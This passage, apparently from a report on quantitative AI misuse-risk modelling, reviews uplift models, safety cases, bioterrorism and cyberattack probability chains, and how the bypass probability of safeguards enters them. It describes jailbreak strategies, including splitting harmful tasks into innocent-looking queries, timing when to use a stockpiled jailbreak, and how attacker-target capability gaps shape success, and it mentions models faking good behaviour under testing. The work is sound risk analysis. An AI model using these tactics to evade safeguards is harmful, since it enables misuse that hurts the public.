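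The fifth assumption is that an attacker makes the same requests in the same order as he would without safeguards. He is more likely to skip the requests that are hardest to get answered, so the model overestimates how much safeguards slow him down. He can also disguise what he wants. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes an attacker who uses a weak AI model that answers anything but can't do the hard parts, and a strong one that refuses harmful requests. He gets help from the strong one by asking it only innocent-looking questions. The red-team exercise captures some of this because red-teamers can split up requests and use other AI models, but it misses any attackers' tricks that they don't think of.

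The last assumption is that an attacker makes a fixed number of requests a day and wouldn't gain much from making more. But an attacker with a working jailbreak might make faster progress by asking far more questions, in which case the model would again understate the risk.

To be safe, Clymer and colleagues recommend setting the number of requests, Q, at an upper bound. This is conservative in the red-team exercise, because the red team can get more answers before the developer fixes a jailbreak. But in the equation for p_post, a higher Q lowers the estimated risk if p_pre stays the same, because the attacker needs more answers to make the same progress and has to spend time evading the safeguards for each one. In the example, raising Q from 100 to 200 requests a month reduces the uplift from $4.7 million to zero, while lowering it to 50 increases the uplift to $10.5 million. A developer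 should therefore try low values of Q as well as high ones.

### When a universal jailbreak suddenly appears

Clymer and colleagues also simulate what happens when somebody publishes a universal jailbreak after release. Attempts begin at random times, and on a chosen day the safeguards stop working altogether. The simulation tracks how the rate of successful attacks changes.

Attackers who are partway through an attempt when the jailbreak appears keep their progress. For example, a six-month attacker from the worked example who spends 3.2 hours per request evading the safeguards might be three months in at that point. His chance of success so far is 1%, which he would have reached after one month with the pre-mitigation assistant. The simulation therefore moves him to the one-month point on the pre-mitigation curve and continues from there. After three more months his chance is 4%, compared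 with 2% if the safeguards had held and 6% if they had never existed.

The risk therefore rises over several months. For the worked example, the added harm from attempts that end at each point, expressed as an annual rate, would be:

| Time since the jailbreak appeared | Added harm, annual rate |
|---|---|
| 0 months | $4.7 million |
| 1 month | $11.3 million |
| 3 months | $18 million |
| 6 months | $28 million |

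In the paper's own simulation, the risk passes the developer's threshold three months after the jailbreak appears. The developer has promised to respond within one month, so it has two months to spare. But the three-month figure comes from illustrative parameters and isn't an estimate for any real assistant. In the worked example, the risk takes three months to reach a threshold of $18 million but less than one month to reach $10 million. If every attacker worked for only a month, the risk would reach its full level within a month.

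The simulation makes three more assumptions. One is that a fully jailbroken assistant behaves like the pre-mitigation version. This is nearly true for the best jailbreaks, since Zhu and colleagues found that the jailbreak best at evading Anthropic's classifiers reduced the models' capabilities by less than 5%.

Another assumption is that an attacker's further progress depends only on his current chance of success and the assistant he is using. That is doubtful, because two attackers with the same chance may have completed different steps. An attacker who needs only laboratory practice will gain little from the jailbreak, while one who is stuck on a technical question may gain a lot.

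The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt or when they start. Wide publicity could easily bring in new attackers, and the risk would then pass the threshold sooner than predicted.

### Responding within a month

The simulation supports three policies. The developer releases the assistant only if its estimated risk is below the threshold. After release, red-teamers keep searching for jailbreaks and watch for those that others publish or sell. If the estimate shows that the risk will pass the threshold, the developer corrects the problem within a month by improving the safeguards or, in extreme cases, restricting access.

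The month is an arbitrary figure, as Clymer and colleagues say themselves, and better safeguards may take longer. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, calculate how long a developer might need to find and fix every attack in a fixed set. If there are N attacks, and testing has at least a chance ε of finding each remaining one in each round, the developer will have fixed them all with probability at least 1 − δ after

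ln(N/δ) / ε rounds

With 1,000 attacks, a 5% chance of finding each one per day and a required probability of 95%, this comes to about 200 days. The calculation also assumes that every fix works and that no later update undoes it. If new features keep adding kinds of attack, the developer may never have all of them fixed. A developer who relies on the one-month policy therefore has to be willing to restrict access.

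Majumdar and Chavan also treat the attacker's effort as a choice. In their model, the defender first decides how much to spend on finding weaknesses and on repairing them after an attack, and the attacker then decides how hard to search. In their numerical experiments, faster repair can shorten the time an attacker has access without making a successful attack less likely. This matters for the one-month policy, which protects against projects that need the assistant for months but does little against an attacker who needs it only for an afternoon.

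Developers can withdraw a model quickly, as Anthropic did in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored access on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls.

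But the developer was responding to a legal order, not to its own estimate of risk. Anthropic believed the order was based on a report of a narrow jailbreak, and said other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could already do what the report described. In terms of the uplift model, Anthropic was arguing that p_none was already as high as p_post. The episode shows that a developer can cut off access in time, but not that it would do so voluntarily when its own estimate passed a threshold.

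### The safety case

Clymer and colleagues combine the evaluations and policies in a safety case. Its top claim is that the assistant doesn't raise a given type of risk above the threshold. Three claims support it:

1. The assistant could push the risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one particular path to harm.
2. With the safeguards and policies in place, the risk from that path stays below the threshold.
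3. The developer will maintain or improve the safeguards for as long as people can use the assistant.

Most of the work goes into supporting the second claim. The developer has to show that it will correct problems within a month, that the red-team exercise and the uplift model, if anything, overestimate the risk, and that the risk would stay below the threshold for the next month even if the safeguards failed today.

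The case depends on the evidence for each claim, and some of that evidence is thin. For the first claim, the paper cites expert assessment of the capability evaluations. Reports that scientists have tried to misuse Claude make it harder to argue that only novices matter. The claim about maintaining the safeguards relies partly on no outsider being likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove them. A thief who copied the model could remove them by fine-tuning, and the red-team results would then no longer apply. The paper also argued in 2025 that models couldn't yet fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. A developer would have to defend that judgement again for models that often recognise tests.

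Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that high confidence in the top claim of a safety case requires extremely high confidence in every claim below it. This case has eleven claims at the lowest level. If the developer were 95% sure of each, and the claims were independent, it would be only 57% sure that all eleven were true. To be 95% sure of them all, it would need to be about 99.5% sure of each.

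This calculation is too harsh in one respect, because the risk may still be below the threshold when one of the claims is false. The claims are also not independent, as Murray and colleagues say in criticizing simple ways of combining confidence. A mistaken threat model could make the request set, the success curves and the simulation wrong at the same time. Murray and colleagues prefer to estimate the probability of each step in an attack, but they concede that the difficulty of reaching high confidence partly applies to their method too.

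### Where the model fits and where it doesn't

Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They think an uncertain model is generally better than none, but advise caution where a decision depends on its details. They also warn against making every assumption conservative, because a developer whose estimates repeatedly overstate the risk will restrict harmless uses and may stop taking the estimates seriously.

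The model works best for harms that require months of effort and many answers. Suppose an attacker needs only five answers during a six-month project. At 3.2 hours each, jailbreaking takes him 16 hours, and the uplift in the worked example is about $27.4 million, the same as with the universal jailbreak. The safeguards are as strong as before, but they delay him little because he needs so few answers. The model is also poorly suited to harms that take only days, since the damage may be done before the developer reacts. Clymer and colleagues leave these harms as an open question.

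Some harms, such as cyberattacks, can come about in so many ways that it's hard to write a set of requests that represents them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are particularly easy or close to legitimate work, because if nobody can get help with those, they probably can't get help with the rest. This makes testing manageable, but it requires evidence that the chosen tasks are the easiest to get past the safeguards.

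The AI Security Institute, which helped write the paper, has published an interactive version of the model and expects developers to adapt it to their own circumstances. No developer seems to have published a safety case that uses it with real figures. The number of attempts and the time attackers spend may be the hardest inputs to supply.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, engineers from other industries make the more basic objection that AI safety cases concentrate on whether a finished system is safe to release. Engineers in other safety-critical industries first try to eliminate a hazard, and reduce the remaining risk only if they can't. For an AI assistant, this could mean removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. In the uplift model, that would lower p_pre and so reduce the risk even if somebody finds a universal jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues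 mention this option in an appendix but say it may not be effective, because much dangerous knowledge also has legitimate uses.

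## Chains of probabilities from model capability to harm

The time-based uplift model takes the number of attempts and the attackers' chances of success as inputs. Researchers can estimate these by dividing the path to harm into steps, assigning a number to each step and multiplying the numbers. They have built such chains for biological attacks and cyberattacks. The chains describe in detail what attackers could do with a capable model, but the main ones assume that safeguards don't stop anyone from using it.

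### Six factors for a lone attacker

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates how likely it is that a lone attacker will deliberately cause an epidemic, and how much AI could add to that likelihood. His model, which the non-profit organisation GovAI published, has six factors:

- A is the number of people with a given level of education who could afford the equipment.
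- L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory if nobody tried to stop them.
- O is the share of those who would also overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory, such as the police.
- R is the share who would try in a given year.
- E is the chance that an attack starts an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people.
- D is the number of deaths in such an epidemic.

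The expected number of deaths per year is

A × L × O × R × E × D

In terms of the formula H = N × b × (p₁ − p₀) × D, A × R is the number of attempts and L × O × E is the chance that an attempt succeeds. When b is 1, the harm that AI adds is the product calculated with AI minus the product calculated without it.

Righetti makes separate estimates for three groups, because they differ greatly in size and skill:

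| Factor | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | People with a science or engineering degree | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success (L) without AI | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Laboratory success (L) with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Success outside the laboratory (O) | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try each year (R) without AI | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
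| Would try each year (R) with AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

His summary table labels O as the share who would be caught or stopped, but the values match his estimates of the share who would succeed. He uses the same values of E (20%) and D (2.5 million deaths) for every group, with or without AI.

The figures with AI are for a hypothetical system that has passed two tests. In a randomised trial, it raised by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who completed the laboratory work within three months. It also helped such graduates write attack plans that a panel of experts rated satisfactory.

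Six experts and five "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. The table shows central estimates, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| Result | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out an attack, Righetti | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Chance of an epidemic per year, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
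| Chance of an epidemic per year, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Deaths per year, reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

Righetti and the reviewers agree that this system would make an epidemic about six or seven times as likely. But the reviewers had read a draft of his reasoning before they answered, which probably pulled their estimates towards his. He acknowledges that he accepted this anchoring in order to give them more information. The reviewers also disagreed strongly with each other, which the medians don't show. Some of their intervals for the same factor didn't overlap.

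### Which factors AI changes

Righetti estimates that AI makes eleven times as many people able to carry out an attack but raises the risk only sevenfold. The risk rises less because biology PhDs, who are the most skilled group and the most likely to try, account for about three quarters of it without AI, and AI only doubles their success in the laboratory. With AI, they account for about a fifth of the risk and other science graduates for about 60%. These shares come from multiplying Righetti's central values.

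Righetti leaves O unchanged because he expects two effects to cancel out. AI would help attackers plan, but the science graduates who could do the laboratory work only with AI would be less capable on average than the few who can do it today, and so more likely to make mistakes elsewhere.

Nearly half of the added risk comes from R. If AI improved people's laboratory skills but nobody new decided to try, the central values would give a 0.69% chance of an epidemic per year instead of 1.14%. Righetti doubles R for people without a biology PhD because an attack looks more attractive when it is more likely to work. That is plausible, but no test of a model can measure it. He also finds that greater laboratory success and a higher R reinforce each other. Raising the laboratory success of science graduates to 10% gives fewer than 10,000 deaths a year, and raising their R to one per million gives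 fewer than 33,000, but doing both gives more than 100,000.

The evidence on R is thin even without AI. Righetti compares the attack with rare crimes for which records exist. Counting people who might have used an epidemic weapon if they could have made one gives an estimate of about 0.01 attempts per million people a year. Counting attempts to assassinate a US president gives about 0.1. Public records can also miss most attempts. They show about 0.3 incidents a year involving the poison ricin in the United States, but some experts told Righetti that the true number was above ten.

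The trial result is easier to measure, but adding the full 10 percentage points to L may be too much. A trial has an organiser who keeps participants working for three months. Righetti estimates that only 32% of attackers who put in one month of effort would persist for three. If AI mainly helps people who finish the three months, many attackers would give up before they benefited. However, the 16% who persist for six months might gain more than the trial showed.

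### Why the central values don't multiply to the results

A 0.15% chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people should mean 3,750 expected deaths a year, but Righetti reports about 2,000. With AI, the chance rises to 1.05%, which should mean 26,250 expected deaths a year, but he reports 14,000.

The difference arises because he runs a computer simulation instead of multiplying the central values. The simulation draws a value for each factor from its range, multiplies these values, and repeats this 100,000 times. The reported 2,000 is the median of the results, the value that half of them exceed. But the 2.5 million deaths is a mean, which a few enormous epidemics pull upwards.

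Righetti models deaths with a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail. If 90% of such a distribution lies between 100,000 and 10 million deaths, its median is 1 million and its mean is about 2.7 million. Multiplying 0.15% by the median gives 1,500, which is closer to his result. A median of 1.3 million would reproduce both of his figures, so his simulation probably uses a slightly different distribution.

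The choice between median and mean matters more for the final result. Expected harm is a mean. If the simulated death tolls are also roughly lognormal, intervals as wide as Righetti's imply means about four times the medians. Expected deaths would then be about 8,000 a year without AI and 58,000 with it, so AI would add about 50,000 deaths a year, compared with 12,000 using the medians. These figures are rough and depend heavily on the worst epidemics in the simulation, but the means are the right figures to compare with a limit on expected harm.

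### Putting safeguards into the chain

Righetti leaves safeguards out of the AI scenario so that decision-makers can judge what safeguards would be worth. The bypass probability b could enter the chain through people's ability to carry out an attack:

ability = baseline + b × (ability with AI − baseline)

The formula used here is an illustration and isn't part of Righetti's model. If 5% of attackers get past the safeguards, science graduates' laboratory success rate is 1% + 0.05 × (11% − 1%) = 1.5%. The number of people able to carry out an attack is 89,000 + 0.05 × (981,000 − 89,000), or about 134,000.

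The formula doesn't settle what happens to R. Safeguards might keep people from believing that AI makes an attack easy, or people might try because of what they have heard about AI and discover the safeguards later. Multiplying Righetti's central values gives these chances of an epidemic per year:

| Bypass probability (b) | If AI draws in nobody new | If R rises as in Righetti's AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
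| 0% | 0.16% | 0.20% |
| 5% | 0.19% | 0.25% |
| 50% | 0.43% | 0.67% |
| 100% | 0.69% | 1.14% |

In the last column, AI adds some risk even if nobody gets past the safeguards, because people who start an attack hoping to use AI may continue without it. At b = 5%, the added risk is more than three times that in the middle column.

As with the skilled attackers and novices in the earlier example, using a single b for everyone can be misleading. Suppose half of the biology PhDs get past the safeguards, perhaps because their questions look like ordinary research, but only 5% of everyone else does. If AI draws in nobody new, the added risk is about 0.08 percentage points, compared with 0.03 points if b is 5% for everyone. The 150,000 PhDs are the smallest group, but they account for three quarters of the 0.08 points because the safeguards work much better against everyone else.

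### What experts expect safeguards and DNA screening to do together

Instead of building up the risk factor by factor, researchers can ask experts for the final probability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then gave new estimates on the assumption that AI had reached certain abilities. The median expert's answers included:

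| Assumption | Chance of an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards and DNA screening | 0.4% |

In the last row, developers would keep the weights of leading models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, and major economies would require companies that make DNA to screen their customers and orders. Together, these measures remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds.

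The combined figure doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from model safeguards. Experts could have given the same answer whether they thought safeguards alone would cut the risk to 0.5% or only to 1.2%. Screening would also stop some attackers who never use AI. If it halved the 0.3% baseline, the remaining 0.4% would include 0.25 percentage points of added risk from AI, rather than 0.1. Comparing 1.25% with 0.4% is therefore not enough to calculate b.

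Righetti's model covers only attacks by individuals, while the survey covers all human-caused epidemics but sets a higher minimum number of deaths. These differences may help explain why the experts expected a smaller relative increase in risk from a larger improvement in AI. They thought that enabling half of non-experts to make the virus would roughly quadruple the risk, while Righetti estimates a sevenfold increase if AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to do so. Much of the risk in the survey may come from causes that this kind of help wouldn't affect.

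The two sets of results aren't independent either. Righetti used the survey to help estimate several of his factors, and the superforecasters who reviewed his model had taken part in the survey.

One of the survey's hypothetical tests was whether AI could match the best team of virologists. Most participants thought this wouldn't happen until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. Taken literally, the median expert's answers imply that the risk for 2028 is 1.5% rather than 0.3%. But an expert who learns that AI passed the test so early may conclude that passing it matters less for real attacks than they had thought.

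### Dividing a cyberattack into steps

Biological attacks are so rare that Righetti has almost no direct data on them. Cyberattacks are common, and analysts have described their stages in detail. The research organisation SaferAI used this information in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025, which contains nine models of different attacks. They range from an amateur redirecting a company's invoice payments to espionage by a powerful state. Each model estimates

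expected loss per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

SaferAI divides the chance of success into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It groups them into 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network or moving from one computer to another. The models include only tactics whose failure would ruin the attack. An attacker therefore has to complete every step, and the chance of success is

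P(step 1) × P(step 2 if step 1 succeeds) × P(step 3 if steps 1 and 2 succeed) × …

To keep the questions simple, SaferAI asks experts for the chance that each step succeeds given that the step before it did. Multiplying these chances gives the correct probability for the whole chain only if success in one step means that all the earlier steps succeeded too, or if the earlier steps have no further effect on the chance that the next one succeeds.

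Sometimes an attacker can complete a step by either of two methods and has time to try both. If the methods work independently with probabilities A and B, the chance that at least one works is

A + B − A × B

With chances of 30% and 20%, this comes to 44%.

These rules leave out some of what happens in real attacks. An attacker may complete a step only partly, or abandon the planned route and try another. A model with a single route will tend to underestimate a flexible attacker's chance of success. An attacker may also move between computers many times, and experts have to give one probability for all the moves.

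### From a benchmark score to a probability

SaferAI needs to know how each factor changes as AI becomes more capable, so it measures capability with two benchmarks of 40 tasks each. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that people found and reported for rewards.

The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and chose five from each benchmark. For Cybench, they used the time the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle. For BountyBench, they used rankings by a language model and had an expert check some of them. They then asked experts questions such as how likely attackers would be to get into the network if they had an AI system that could do every task up to a given one.

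Murray and colleagues designed the method so that, once experts have answered these questions, anyone with a new model's benchmark scores can look up the matching estimates instead of organising another study. The estimates are only as reliable as the experts' guesses about what a score means in a real attack, because nobody has data that directly link the two.

SaferAI connects the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which others. Arrows lead from the benchmark scores to the number of attackers, the attempts, the steps and the damage, which together determine the total loss. An AI system that improves one step will often improve others too, and the network captures part of this by making many factors depend on the same score.

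A simulation calculates the total by repeatedly picking one expert at random, drawing a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplying the values. Using one expert at a time preserves correlations between the factors. Suppose one expert thinks AI will double both the number of attacks and their chance of success, while another expects no change. The first predicts four times the harm and the second predicts the same harm as before, for an average of 2.5 times. Averaging their answers for each factor first would give 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times.

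### Ransomware against a small company

In one of the nine scenarios, a criminal group of about ten people with about $1 million in resources attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees. It gets in through a flaw in a public web application, steals the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands an average ransom of about $100,000.

SaferAI asked 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI on this scenario, and nine agreed to take part. The model has ten factors and each benchmark has five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to give 50 estimates. For each one, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and gave a second set of estimates.

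The following calculation uses a shorter version of the scenario with invented numbers:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 25 | 1.25 |
| Gets into the network | 20% | 30% | 1.5 |
| Runs its own software there | 50% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Reaches the important computers | 50% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Steals and encrypts the data | 80% | 80% | 1 |
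| Damage per successful attack | $500,000 | $500,000 | 1 |
| Expected loss per year | $40 million | $129.6 million | 3.24 |

No factor rises by more than half, but the combined increases more than triple the loss. The chance that an attempt succeeds rises from 4% to 8.64%.

SaferAI also calculates how much each factor contributes to the change. Because the factors multiply, it compares the logarithms of their ratios:

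share of the increase = log(ratio for the factor) / log(ratio for the total)

In this example, the higher chance of success accounts for about two thirds of the increase, and the extra groups and attempts account for the rest. If some factors fall while others rise, SaferAI divides each factor's logarithm by the sum of the logarithms' absolute values, so a falling factor gets a negative share.

### What the nine models found

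SaferAI compares attackers without useful AI to attackers with the best AI of October 2025, and to attackers whose AI can do the hardest benchmark tasks. The best systems of October 2025 could do 55% of the tasks in Cybench and 12.5% of those in BountyBench. The estimates imply that these systems increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. AI that could do the hardest tasks would increase it considerably further. OpenAI's Astra, which can turn unknown flaws in well-protected software into working attacks, is probably closer to that level than to the best systems of October 2025.

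Which of the four main factors contributes most to the increase depends on the scenario. AI mainly makes attacks more likely to succeed in some scenarios, and mainly increases their number or the damage they cause in others. The number of attempts per attacker is never the most important factor. Of the steps in an attack, AI tends to help most with getting into a network, running harmful software there and causing the final damage. Neither amateurs nor experts consistently benefit more from AI.

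The human experts worked only on the ransomware scenario for small companies. For the other eight, SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five imaginary cybersecurity experts, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, the model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total loss could be more than ten times the model's. The other eight scenarios may therefore understate the effect of AI.

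In two scenarios, espionage by a state and ransomware against large companies, the estimates imply that the best AI of 2025 reduced the expected loss. Part of the reason is that the simulated experts thought unreliable AI tools could get in the attackers' way. Another part comes from how SaferAI turns an expert's range into a mean. For quantities such as damage, it uses

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

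Suppose the most likely damage without AI is $1 million, within a range from $100,000 to $10 million. The mean is $2.35 million. If a simulated expert estimates that AI raises the most likely damage to $1.1 million but gives a range of only $800,000 to $1.5 million, the mean falls to about $1.12 million. The expected loss halves even though the most likely damage rises slightly. SaferAI found that its simulated experts often gave ranges that were too narrow, so the two reductions are weak evidence that AI hinders attackers.

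The largest increase from the AI of 2025 was in the amateur phishing scenario. The simulated experts gave sensible reasons, such as AI's ability to write personalized emails and collect information about the victims. But neither benchmark tests how well a model can deceive people, so this result depends more on the simulated experts' general knowledge than on the benchmark scores.

SaferAI advises against using the exact numbers to make decisions. The models also leave out improvements in defence, on the assumption that attackers will adopt AI faster than defenders. The method is currently more useful for finding which steps and assumptions matter most than for estimating losses in dollars.

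### The assumption of free access

SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* leaves safeguards out of its calculations. It assumes that attackers have complete access to an AI system's dangerous capabilities, either because they have bypassed its safeguards or because they use a modified open-weight model, which is equivalent to setting the bypass rate b to 1.

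SaferAI suggests that a later version could include the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. It left this factor out because reports showed that determined attackers could still jailbreak leading models. Leaving it out was reasonable in 2025 and still is for attackers who can use a capable open-weight model. It is less reasonable for the best-protected models of 2026, which can take specialists hours or days to jailbreak.

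As in Righetti's chain, the new factor should multiply only the increase:

loss with safeguards = loss without AI + b × (loss with AI − loss without AI)

In the ransomware example, a b of 10% gives a loss of $40 million + 0.1 × $89.6 million, or about $49 million. Multiplying the whole loss with AI by 10% would give $13 million, which is less than the $40 million the groups would cause without AI. The formula assumes that the 20 extra groups attack only if they get the model's help.

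Applying b separately to each factor would give a lower answer. The chance of getting into the network would rise from 20% to 21%, the number of groups from 100 to 102, and so on, for a total loss of $45.7 million. The added loss would be $5.7 million instead of about $9 million. This method assumes that attackers must gain access to the model again at each step. In practice, a group with a universal jailbreak can use the model throughout the attack, so its chances rise at all the steps together. If each step needs a different jailbreak, the lower figure may be more accurate.

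### Other chains

Murray and colleagues describe several related methods. Wisakanto and colleagues propose a shorter chain:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse if it exists) × P(harm if misused)

They place the likelihood and severity of harm in broad bands instead of exact numbers, which better reflects how little anyone knows about some of these quantities. However, the second term combines the chance that somebody wants to misuse the model with the chance that they get past the safeguards, so an analyst who wants to know what better safeguards would achieve has to separate the two.

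Rodriguez and colleagues estimate the resources an attack takes instead of probabilities. They draw on more than 12,000 incidents in which attackers used or tried to use AI, and look for bottlenecks, which they define as steps that take at least 10% of an attack's total resources. They then measure how much AI reduces the resources needed for those steps.

This approach can easily include the cost of evading safeguards. Suppose one step of an attack costs $40,000 and AI halves that cost, saving the attacker $20,000. If getting past the safeguards costs $5,000, the attacker still saves $15,000. If it costs $25,000, using the model makes the attack $5,000 more expensive.

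## Objections to multiplying uncertain terms

The Safety Gap Toolkit, the uplift model and the probability chains all multiply numbers that somebody has guessed or measured only roughly. Their results are reliable only if five assumptions hold, at least approximately:

1. Each term measures what its name says.
2. Each term is conditional on the ones before it.
3. Attackers don't change their plans in response to the defences.
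4. Every step in the chain is necessary, and no other route leads to the harm.
5. The errors in the terms don't build up until the product is useless.

None of the five assumptions is strictly true. The important questions are how wrong the risk estimate can be when one fails and whether an analyst can correct the error.

### Test scores in place of the real quantities

Nobody can measure an attacker's chance of success directly, so analysts use test scores as proxies. A model can score well on these tests and still give an attacker little help. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had matched the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. That summer, the non-profit Active Site ran a laboratory trial that gave 153 novices eight weeks and all the materials to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts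 Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 5.2% of those with access to AI models finished all three tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Some of the models had their biosecurity safeguards turned off, so refusals alone probably don't explain the result.

Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With numbers this small, a rough 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better. The trial is therefore strong evidence against a large uplift from mid-2025 models, but not against an uplift of five points.

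One reply is that a proxy doesn't have to equal the real quantity, as long as analysts know roughly how the two are related. Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters how different trial results would change their estimates of the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. If a new trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold gain in the laboratory would therefore only slightly more than double the estimated risk. This may be partly because the estimates include laboratory accidents, which have little to do with novices.

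An analyst can build a conversion like this into the chain instead of assuming that risk rises in proportion to the score. But the conversion is itself a judgement, so it adds another uncertain term.

### Capability and bypass depend on each other

Multiplying terms gives the wrong result when they aren't conditional on each other, as the ten-question example, the layers of safeguards and the jailbreak tax showed earlier. More generally, how easily attackers get past a model's safeguards may depend on the capabilities of both that model and the attackers' own AI models.

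In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had AI models attack each other. They fine-tuned 22 models so they would no longer refuse to take part in red-teaming, and tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The attackers used four published methods that imitate human persuasion and trickery, with up to 25 tries at each harmful request. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

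More capable attackers succeeded more often, and more capable targets were harder to jailbreak. Success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues define the gap between them as

gap = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(t / (1 − t))

where a is the attacker's score and t the target's. With s as the attack success rate, the median trend across targets is

ln(s / (1 − s)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

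An attacker that scores the same as its target succeeds on 31% of requests. If the attacker scores 80% and the target 95%, the rate is 3%. If someone then releases an open-weight model that scores 95% and attackers switch to it, the rate rises to 31%, even though the target and its safeguards haven't changed. The best attacker in the experiment scored about 62%, so these figures extrapolate well beyond the data.

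Greater capability in the target model therefore raises the product by increasing uplift and lowers it by making safeguards harder to bypass. Panfilov and colleagues represent a human red-teamer by a fixed capability score of 89.8%. On their trend, this attacker succeeds on 64% of requests against a target that scores 80%, and on 11% against one that scores 95%. If those rates were bypass probabilities, the more capable model would add less risk unless its uplift were about six times as large. If attackers' own tools improved as fast as the target, the bypass probability would stay the same and risk would rise in proportion to uplift.

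An analyst shouldn't assume, without testing, that a capable model is hard to jailbreak. Panfilov and colleagues forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as models overtake them. This hasn't yet happened for specialists, since AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in about six hours in 2026. AISI also found almost no relationship between capability and robustness. That is compatible with Panfilov and colleagues' findings, because AISI's experts learn as they go and often attack systems with separate classifiers, while most of the targets in Panfilov and colleagues' experiment were open-weight models that relied on their own refusals. The same experiment included four early Llama models that were much harder to jailbreak than their capability scores predicted, probably because of heavier safety training.

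Timing can also link the two terms. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a 2026 blog post, argues that an attacker with a strong jailbreak may save it for a more capable model. Using it now risks revealing it to the developer, who may then fix it. In the post's toy model, the expected value of waiting Δ months, relative to using the jailbreak today, is

2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

Here h is the jailbreak's half-life, the time after which it has a 50% chance of still working, and τ is the time it takes for model capability to double. The value is highest at a delay of

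h / ln 2 − τ

or zero if that is negative. The post takes a doubling time of 4.3 months from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI models can complete. An attacker whose jailbreak has a half-life of three months should then use it practically at once. With a half-life of a year, he should wait 13 months. The jailbreak would have only a 47% chance of still working, but it would be worth four times as much if it did, so waiting nearly doubles its expected value.

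These results depend heavily on the post's assumptions that attackers plan strategically, that developers fix the jailbreaks they discover, and that each doubling of capability adds the same amount to a jailbreak's value. If each doubling of capability also doubled the value, an attacker would wait forever whenever the jailbreak's half-life was longer than the capability doubling time. Some attackers, such as an extortionist who needs money this month, won't wait at all. The post offers no direct evidence that anyone is stockpiling jailbreaks, though its author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are.

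The toy model is still useful for showing the direction of a possible error. If the best jailbreaks appear only when a model is worth attacking, bypass probability and uplift will rise together, and multiplying this year's bypass probability by next year's uplift would underestimate the risk.

### Attackers who respond to the defences

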